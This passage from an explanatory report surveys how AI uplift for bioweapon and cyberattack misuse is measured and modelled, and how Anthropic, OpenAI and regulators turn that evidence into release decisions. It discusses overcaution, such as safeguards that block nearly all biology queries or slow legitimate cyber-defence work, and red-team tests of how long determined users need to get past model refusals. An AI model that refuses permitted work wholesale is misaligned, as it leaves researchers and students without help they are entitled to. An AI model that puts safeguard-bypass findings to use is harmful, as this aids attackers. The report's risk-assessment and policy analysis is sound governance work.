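In METR's first study, in early 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The second study began in August 2025 with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more).

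METR thinks developers probably did gain more from AI by early 2026, but considers these data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. Developers submitted their own tasks, and METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. These were probably the tasks AI would have helped with most. Other developers did not want to take part at all, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to recruit and keep people. It concluded that the study had probably underestimated the benefit of AI.

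Novices in a laboratory trial would be less affected, since they don't choose their tasks and rarely have an established way of using AI for lab work. But they could still decline to join, or leave after being assigned to the control group. If the keenest AI users declined or left, the trial would give a poor estimate of uplift for the users who might gain most.

### Comparing a newer model with an older one

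A trial can avoid this problem by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants each had eight hours of active working time for the same task, speeding up a program that fine-tunes (further trains) an existing AI model.

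In a pilot on a single AI research task, people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of about 1.8. The speed-up doesn't mean that their results were 1.8 times as good. The pilot didn't test misuse, so it illustrates a method but doesn't estimate how much more the newer model would help a novice with biology or a cyberattack.

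With this design, nobody has to work without AI, so fewer people have a reason to decline to take part. The two groups' expectations should also be more alike than in a trial where one group knows it has been denied AI. Comparing the older and newer models directly in one round also gives a more precise result. In the invented example, with 100 people using each model, the difference would still be 10 points, but the interval would be narrower, from −4 to 24. Two separate rounds, each with its own control group, would need nearly four times as many people in total to be equally precise.

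The main drawback is that the trial doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. Suppose a task takes ten hours without AI, and people are 1.8 times as fast with the newer model as with the older one. If the older model slows them down to 12 hours, the newer one brings the time to 6.7 hours, which is 1.5 times as fast as without AI. If the older model cuts the time to five hours, the newer one brings it to 2.8 hours, which is 3.6 times as fast as without AI.

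This kind of trial would suit a company that wants to know what a new model adds to one that people can already use. It can't show how far AI has lowered the skill threshold compared with when people had only the internet, and small reductions from one model to the next could add up unnoticed.

A cheaper way to update an old trial is to give its tasks to a newer model working alone. Anthropic did this with an earlier robotics exercise in which one team used Claude and another worked without it. On the four tasks both teams finished, the team without Claude took 361 minutes and the team with Claude took 181. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 needed less than ten minutes. With only one team in each condition, the exercise is weak evidence of how much Claude helped people, but the newer model's time shows how quickly such a comparison can become outdated. The method only works for tasks a model can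 do alone, which excludes most bench work by novices.

### Common standards

The practitioners' proposals mostly require organisations to cooperate. Paskov and colleagues report support for shared libraries of tasks, agreed rules for choosing control groups, and guarantees from developers that a model won't change during a study. They also pass on a suggestion to use the gradual release of new products as a natural experiment, provided that early access doesn't depend on users' ability or interest. That could work for ordinary jobs, but it is less promising for misuse because researchers can't normally observe whether people with early access have become better at causing harm.

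Shared tasks would make rounds easier to compare. But if the tasks became public, new models might learn the answers in training, and detailed biology or cybersecurity tasks could help an attacker. The interviewees therefore suggested giving full details only to approved readers.

Outsiders often get too little information to tell whether two studies are comparable. One practitioner said that the documents companies publish with their models often omit whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they answered multiple-choice questions or wrote a plan. Three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews were not expected to be published. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide less information about the companies' own trials than about other trials.

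Medicine has long had standard checklists for reporting trials, and researchers have extended them to cover medical AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* argues that these checklists are not enough, because they assume a medical setting and a treatment that stays the same. Its 33 guidelines include fixing the model version, checking whether the control group used AI, and describing exactly which people and tasks the findings apply to.

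It also sets a stricter significance threshold of 0.5%, instead of the usual 5%, for new claims that AI caused an effect. This would prevent many false alarms, but a trial designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a given effect would need about 70% more participants. That is a drawback for a safety test, because larger trials cost more and take longer to recruit, which makes it harder to run two a year, and smaller trials held to the stricter threshold would miss more real effects.

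## Turning uplift into an estimate of risk

A trial can show how many more people succeed at a task with AI, but not how many attacks would follow or how much harm they would do. To estimate that, researchers combine evidence about ability with assumptions about attackers and their targets. Most published models multiply a few numbers:

expected harm per year = people who could try × share who do try × chance of success × harm from each success

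A lower skill threshold raises the first term, because more people have the skill to try. It also raises the third, because those who could already try become more likely to succeed. Modellers have to avoid counting the same gain in both terms. If the first term includes only people skilled enough to succeed, it already contains most of AI's effect. AI might also raise the second term by making an attack seem easier, but uplift trials don't measure that.

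### A model of lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies this approach to individuals and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The model begins with everyone who could afford the equipment, sorts them by education, and estimates what share of each group could make a known virus in a working laboratory. The last column of the table describes a hypothetical future AI that raises the share of science graduates who could do this by 10 percentage points and helps people write attack plans that experts rate as satisfactory.

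| Group | People worldwide | Able to do the laboratory work | Able with the hypothetical AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 | 20% | 40% |
| Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 1% | 11% |
| Everyone else with enough money | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% |

Other factors cover obstacles outside the laboratory, the share of able people who would try, the chance that an outbreak would spread, and the number of people it would kill. Righetti's central estimate of the annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Estimated deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) reviewed the work, and their median estimates of the annual chance were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

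Righetti published the inputs, so readers can check what drives the result. By the rounded figures, people with PhDs account for about 70% of the risk without AI but less than 20% in the AI scenario. The scenario also assumes that able people without PhDs become twice as likely to try. Without that assumption, the risk in the AI scenario would be about 40% lower. A good part of the increase therefore comes from a judgement about intent rather than skill.

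### Many amateurs or a few experts

Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) compares amateur "biohackers", disgruntled postdocs and hostile governments without estimating the risk from any of them. It models an attack as a chain of steps from intent to a biological event, and the attacker has to pass every one. In the model, a few attackers have a great deal of power (roughly, ability and resources) and most have very little. The chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve.

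*Who Should We Fear More* finds that if an event did occur, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. But weaker actors quickly become more likely to be responsible as the number of necessary steps falls. Suppose, for example, that a million amateurs each have a 10% chance of passing any given step, and 1,000 specialists each have a 70% chance. If they all tried, about one amateur and 118 specialists would complete six steps, while about 1,000 amateurs and 343 specialists would complete three.

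A tool that completes a step for its user leaves the user fewer steps to complete, so it could change who poses the greatest risk even if it helped specialists very little. This result depends on every step being necessary. It also leaves out how often each kind of actor would want to attack, which could easily outweigh the differences in ability.

### Trained people or novices

Some biosecurity researchers think uplift to trained people matters more than uplift to novices, and comes earlier. People with partial training can ask better questions and judge the answers, so they may benefit from AI long before novices can finish a hard task with it. A safety rule triggered only by novices' success would then take effect too late. Trained people may also do more harm per attempt. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme involved people with advanced scientific training and, according to investigators,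 so did the 2001 anthrax letters.

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson make a related complaint in TIME. They say AI safety work focuses too much on a lone attacker with a virus, leaving states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

The main argument for measuring novices is that there are so many of them. By Righetti's figures, if the share of people able to do the laboratory work rose by one percentage point among both PhDs and graduates, another 1,500 PhDs and 200,000 graduates could do it. If able people in both groups were equally likely to attack, the increase among graduates would add more than 130 times as much risk.

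Testing novices also gives clearer results, because they all start with little skill and random assignment can produce similar groups fairly easily. Experts vary more, since one may have three years of experience and another twenty. Researchers can account for this by comparing each expert's work with and without AI, but they then need pairs of tasks that are equally difficult for that person.

Trained people plausibly gain first, but the trials so far don't establish this. In OpenAI's trial, experts gained more than students, but the experts also had a version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. In RAND's cyberattack trial, novices gained more, though the difference could be due to chance. In Righetti's model, trained people account for most of the risk now, but would account for much less if AI greatly improved novices' chances, so each side may be right about a different period. A trial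 in which novices gain nothing therefore doesn't show that AI has left today's risk unchanged.

The risk also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that of would-be attackers who put in a month of effort, about 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. But typical forecasts in a survey that Righetti used implied that about 63% of graduates' successes without AI would come from people willing to spend at least a year. To raise the total number of successes substantially, AI would probably have to help people who now give up within three to six months, which would require speeding up their work a lot.

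### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports that survey. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change if AI reached various levels of ability, and if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

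| Condition | Experts' median estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on suppliers of genetic material | 0.4% |

The assumed safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the increase. They include protection against attempts to bypass a model's refusals, and laws requiring suppliers to screen customers and orders, so the last row doesn't show how much AI companies could achieve alone. It is also a forecast of how well the measures would work, not a test of them.

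The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. If half of all non-experts could make a virus, that would be much more direct evidence of danger than a high score on a written test, but the experts' median estimate was slightly higher for the test. The experts may have treated both conditions as signs that AI had become very capable, without working out how each would lead to an epidemic.

Most of the people surveyed expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. When Parry and colleagues later surveyed a different group about a similar kind of outbreak, the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, so the early result doesn't mean that experts now put the risk at 1.5%. People who learn that AI has passed a test early may decide that the test was a poorer sign of danger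 than they had thought.

This second survey asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the Active Site laboratory trial.

| Median forecast | Novices succeeding without AI | Novices succeeding with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster misjudged both how hard the work was and how much AI would help. Virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated success rates the most. That ordering could be partly due to chance, since the groups were small and there was only one trial. Even so, it is a reason to be cautious about risk models that rely mainly on specialists for their inputs.

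Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates were also closer together, which may be partly because the forecasters had seen one another's predictions.

Parry and colleagues also asked people to estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift among novices a little more than doubled the estimated risk. That makes sense if much of the risk comes from other sources covered by the question, such as trained attackers and laboratory accidents. If the risk from novices rose fivefold and nothing else changed, these figures would imply that novices accounted for about a third of the original risk.

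### A safety case based on delay

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary company whose AI, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

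Their model estimates risk from the number of attempts a year (a), the harm from each success (D) and the chance of success after a given amount of time:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on an attempt, and f(t) describes how common it is for people to spend that long. The integral averages the chance of success over everyone who tries. The company calculates this once for a world without its AI and once for a world with the AI and its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call the difference "uplift", but it is a difference in expected harm, not the difference in performance that trials measure.

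The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. The company pays testers to find out how long a determined user would need to get the model's help despite the safeguards. If that takes d extra days, the user's chance of success after t + d days is the same as after t days without safeguards. Some people will give up during the delay, so the overall risk falls even if the safeguards can't stop everyone. AISI, some of whose staff worked on the example, presents this model as the link between tests of safeguards and estimates of real-world risk.

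The company must also be able to respond if its safeguards fail after release. In an illustrative simulation, the safeguards suddenly stop working altogether, and the risk takes three months to pass the company's limit. The company has promised to fix such problems, or restrict access to the model, within one month. That would be soon enough in this example, but not if someone could do serious harm within days. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem, and describe the whole calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

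Two of the argument's assumptions are especially doubtful. The first is that the number of attempts stays the same even after the safeguards fail, although news of an unprotected model could encourage more people to try. The second, which experts must confirm, is that the AI can't add much risk except by helping novices. If trained people benefit from the AI first, a company could accurately calculate the risk from novices and still miss most of the danger.

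### SaferAI's cyber models

Cyberattacks are much more common than biological ones, so modellers have more data to work with. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation SaferAI, models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the financial damage per success.

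After estimating the risk with little or no AI, the researchers asked how each number would change if AI could solve progressively harder tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks. Nine human specialists gave estimates for one of the nine risk models. Because this took weeks or months, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts for the other eight. They then repeatedly drew values from the estimated ranges by computer and multiplied them to get a range of possible annual losses for each kind of attack.

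For seven of the nine, estimated losses were higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without it. All four factors contributed, and neither low-skilled nor high-skilled attackers consistently gained more. The two estimates that fell are probably misleading. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder these attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. Narrower ranges can lower the average by removing a small chance of enormous losses, even if typical losses stay the same.

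On the one model both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues therefore think the simulated estimates may be too low, and advise against using any of the exact figures for decisions.

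The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI, and they leave out new defences, so their estimates are too high if safeguards work or defenders improve their protection. But the late-2025 estimates probably understate what attackers could do with today's agents, because they are based on AI that solved only 55% of the tasks in one benchmark and 12.5% in the other.

### Rare events and guessed inputs

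Forecasts of rare events are hard to check. If the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, there is a 97% chance of getting through ten years without one. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. A decade without such an epidemic would therefore be little help in telling which estimate was better, although one is five times the other. Cyberattacks provide more data, but attackers hide their failures and victims often hide their losses.

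Without such checks, modellers have to rely on judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends expert estimates as a starting point that evaluations and uplift studies would ideally replace over time, and notes that US nuclear regulators also use them. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median risk estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of forecasters gave risks from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

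Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, doubts that an untrained loner could carry out such an attack and asks what the probabilities are supposed to be. He cites Milton Leitenberg, who in 2005 accused bioterrorism studies of using spurious statistics. The warning about precise-looking numbers with weak support is fair, but a risk assessment without numbers would still rest on guesses. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing the numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

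New evidence can then replace individual guesses. Righetti's AI scenario assumes that the share of graduates who could complete the laboratory work rises by 10 percentage points. The Active Site trial, which used an easier virus, is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not produce a gain that large within eight weeks.

### When steps depend on each other

Multiplying the average success rates for each step gives the chance of completing them all only if the steps are independent. In practice, people who are good at one step tend to be good at others. For example, if half of a group has a 90% chance of passing any step and the other half has a 10% chance, the average is 50%, and multiplying it across five steps gives a 3% chance of passing them all. The true figure is about 30%, because the more capable half has a 59% chance of passing all five. Results on the Active Site trial's three core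 tasks showed a similar pattern.

Righetti allows for this by raising the estimated chance that people who have already succeeded in the laboratory will overcome later obstacles. Murray and colleagues ask experts for the chance of passing each step given success at the previous one. This method is better than assuming the steps are independent, but harder for the experts. It also treats every step as either passed or failed, although a poor result at one step could cause trouble later.

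### One model, opposite decisions

Even a well-built model can be too uncertain to settle whether an AI's risk counts as severe. Righetti values the roughly 12,000 additional deaths a year in the AI scenario at about $100 billion, which is OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. But the 90% interval for total deaths in that scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000, or about $10 billion to $2.5 trillion at the same value per death. Depending on which end of the interval they believed, people could argue that the AI fell well short of OpenAI's threshold or far exceeded it.

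The estimate also depends on whether it uses the median or the average. Righetti's figures of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths are medians of simulated outcomes. The averages are higher because a few outcomes are extremely bad. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, a common assumption for quantities like this, the average would be about four times the median. A decision-maker who wants to limit expected deaths should use the average, but it depends heavily on the most extreme outcomes, which forecasters know least about.

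## How measurements enter release decisions

Most AI companies base release decisions on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. They judge whether a new model has reached a threshold, and rarely estimate expected deaths. Trials and tests provide evidence for that judgement, and the wording of the threshold determines which results are relevant.

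### Whose skill each threshold names

The table compares the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the September 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Threshold | Whose ability | How much help counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could be catastrophic |
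| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replaces a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps hundreds, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |
| OpenAI, High | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enables the expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a biological threat without human involvement |
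| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

Many participants in the novice trials had less training than the people described in Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for known weapons, so a science graduate might succeed at a task where those participants failed. Participants in the Active Site trial were a closer match, since half came from biological fields. The closest published evidence for Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold is the company's crop-defence exercise, which had no control group.

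None of the five thresholds gives a number. "Significant" help could mean doubling a tiny chance of success or enabling half of all science graduates to succeed, so two people could accept the same trial result and disagree about whether a model had crossed the line. The companies are more specific about the baseline. OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. For its novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed baselines like these prevent small gains from one model to the next from adding up unnoticed.

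OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks does not mention human skill. Google DeepMind's threshold covers uplift in high-impact attacks. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

The companies also differ in how they use evidence. OpenAI runs automated tests before each major release and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. An internal group of senior staff can then request "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or expert red-teaming, before making an overall judgement. Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests, meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance in October 2024, because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and now asks for a strong argument instead.

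Anthropic's approach lets it use better evidence as it appears, but outsiders can't tell beforehand what result would change a decision. The 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made a similar complaint about OpenAI, whose framework gives no details of the tests.

### Protections for Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model crossed its threshold for helping people who have basic technical training. Anthropic had not concluded that the model did cross it, but its policy required the same safeguards in either case, so it added filters that block dangerous answers, closer monitoring and stronger security.

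In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic set a qualitative goal: to identify the most likely ways AI could help people build such weapons and obstruct them significantly. It did not try to calculate the remaining risk because, it explained, nobody had yet established empirically that AI could provide this help, and there were no solid real-world statistics from which to estimate the risk. Anthropic also considered a stricter reading of its policy that would have required it to block every route or make its safeguards completely effective, but rejected that reading as disproportionate.

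Anthropic also designed the safeguards on the assumption that non-experts would need substantial help over weeks or months, with dozens of questions. It provisionally left threats that needed only a short exchange out of its main analysis, and acknowledged that its protection against them was weaker. The assumption is plausible, but the published trials haven't tested it directly.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

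Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report covering all its public models every three to six months. For each threat, Anthropic has to describe the evidence about the models' abilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. It assesses known and novel weapons separately.

The report of 14 August 2026 covered the period up to 15 July. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from both known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about novel ones. In June, Anthropic had treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the threshold for known weapons but not for novel ones.

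Anthropic therefore handled uncertainty differently at the two thresholds. It applied safeguards to Opus 4 simply because it could not rule out danger. With Mythos 5, it relied on its best judgement that the model fell short of the threshold, despite its doubts.

The difference was smaller in practice, because Claude Fable 5 came out in the same month with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* attributes this to concern about dual-use research and about sophisticated attackers, including states. The formal classification still matters because, for models past the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry meet a higher standard. Under that standard, even well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to bypass the safeguards reliably or do catastrophic harm with a stolen model. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet it if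 its competitors don't.

The August report also disclosed a failure that no uplift trial could have detected. Anthropic had introduced bioweapon filters because of its test results, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. This was less dangerous than switching the filters off for everyone, because contractors are a smaller and more easily traced group than the public.

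### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI's decision about its Astra model began the same way as Anthropic's about Opus 4. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tightened its security, monitored Astra more closely and paused any internal work on it that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

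By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence, which it set out in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Because the model might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and developed working attacks. OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

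This evidence came from the model's own performance. OpenAI cited no trial comparing people with and without the model, and didn't need one, because the threshold concerns attacks that require no human guidance.

Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. In tests that tried to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals are only one layer of protection, so not all of the responses to the other 8.5% would have reached a user. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

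The designation therefore changed how OpenAI released the model but did not stop the release. It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own framework. The 2025 text calls for the company to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described that update as future work.

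OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August, four days before the designation, it resumed a large training run. If the new controls count as the missing standard, OpenAI had met the condition for continuing. On a stricter reading, it should have defined the standard in its framework first. The 2025 commentary had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capability. A company that delays specifying them has to decide which responses are adequate when it already has a valuable model waiting for release.

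OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the company's protections more systematically than before, with separate measures for research, internal use and public release.

### Who has to prove what

Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 both acted without waiting for proof that their models would help attackers. Whether to wait is a question about the burden of proof, and it matters most when a trial finds no significant effect.

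| Trial result | If danger must be shown | If safety must be shown |
|---|---|---|
| No significant gain, wide interval | No new safeguards | Safeguards, because a large gain is still possible |
| No significant gain, narrow interval | No new safeguards | No new safeguards, if the interval excludes any gain that matters |
| Clear and substantial gain | Safeguards | Safeguards |

If the worry is that AI could double novices' chance of success, the main result of the Active Site trial belongs in the first row. The trial did not rule out a doubling, so a company that had to show its model was safe before release could not have used the trial to do so. A company that would withhold a model only if there was evidence of danger could have gone ahead with the release.

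A trial would need about six times as many people as Active Site's to reliably rule out a doubling of the success rate. Suppose AI has no effect and 6.6% of people succeed either way, as in Active Site's control group. Researchers would then need about 460 people in each group, by a standard approximation, for an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval fell below a risk ratio of 2. Larger gains are easier to rule out, and Active Site's results did rule out a gain of 10 percentage points, at least for those people, tasks and models. A company that wants to show safety therefore has to specify how large a gain would matter, which is not defined in any of the thresholds.

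The main argument for requiring proof of danger is that safeguards also hinder harmless users. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including cybersecurity defense. Blocking almost all biology queries affects many more researchers and students than attackers. And because no trial can show that uplift is exactly zero, a company could keep restrictions indefinitely without any evidence that they prevent harm. Those who, like Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, think practical skill remains a strong barrier have particular reason to worry about this.

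The main argument for requiring proof of safety is that the first conclusive evidence of danger might be an attack. Requiring proof of danger would also give a company a reason to run a small trial that would probably miss it, while such a trial wouldn't help a company that had to prove safety. The developer is also better placed than anyone else to produce the evidence, because it has the model, the usage records and the money for testing.

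The more expensive a precaution is, the more evidence developers should require before taking it. Suppose safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm if a model is dangerous (these figures are invented). On average, the safeguards are worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.5%. If they cost $5 billion, the chance would have to exceed 50%. It is therefore reasonable to add filters to a hosted model on much weaker evidence than would justify cancelling its release, and Anthropic and OpenAI have behaved roughly this way.

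A drawback of adding safeguards early is that the company then has less reason to keep measuring, since another trial may not change its decision.

Companies have begun to accept more of the burden of proof for other risks. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for its most capable future models instead of relying on those judgements alone. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI hopes such documents will eventually become full safety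 cases, but acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

### Why reversibility matters

A company that hosts a model can correct a mistake after release, and it can start with strict safeguards and relax them later. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that it could often fix a newly found weakness in its filters within one to ten days.

If a trial found unexpected uplift from an open-weight model after its release, the developer could only make its next model safer or warn governments and suppliers. It therefore needs stronger evidence before release, including evidence about changes users might make to the model. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should consider further training the model themselves if the company plans to publish its parameters. Open release also lets researchers inspect the model and keeps users from depending on one company.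 The developer has to weigh these benefits against the risk of a mistaken release, which nobody can undo.

On AISI's cyber tests in July 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. If that gap persisted, an open-weight model with cyber abilities like those of GPT-6 Astra would appear between about January and April 2027. OpenAI's safeguards would then have given defenders a few months to fix weaknesses, or longer if the open-weight model's developer decided not to publish it.

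A lag this short also makes slow trials less useful. If the lag in biology was similar to the one in cybersecurity, open-weight models were about as capable as the models in the Active Site trial by the time its results came out. A null result would still be reassuring about those open-weight models, but a finding of substantial uplift might have come too late to affect their release.

Open-weight releases can also affect safeguards at other companies. OpenAI's framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, if an argument about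 competitors' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

If each company lowered its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, that developer would in effect set the standard. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. This would at least help people keep track of the total risk.

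### What the law requires

Laws on frontier AI mostly regulate how companies assess and disclose risks. None of the main ones sets a numerical limit on uplift or requires a trial with people.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. One risk the code covers is that a model could significantly lower the barriers that keep malicious people from using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which is close to the idea of a skill threshold. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to define levels of risk in advance, allow a margin for uncertainty, and release a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. Developers therefore have to justify a release, but they also decide how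 much risk is acceptable.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach these duties, and it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Such an order could stop the developer of an open-weight model from distributing it further but could not retrieve existing copies.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Under the law, catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1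 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a risk could fall under the California law without meeting OpenAI's definition.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version legislators first passed would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. The final version makes companies more open about their decisions but doesn't give the state a general power to stop a release it considers too dangerous.

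These laws have led companies to write further documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, includes risk levels for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and a process for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also addresses legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents. To learn why a company released a model, readers may therefore have to consult its policy, its legal framework and its report on the model, each with somewhat different thresholds.

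### Developers as judges of their own evidence

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, people who benefit from a release make the final judgment on the evidence. Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject, with oversight from a board committee.

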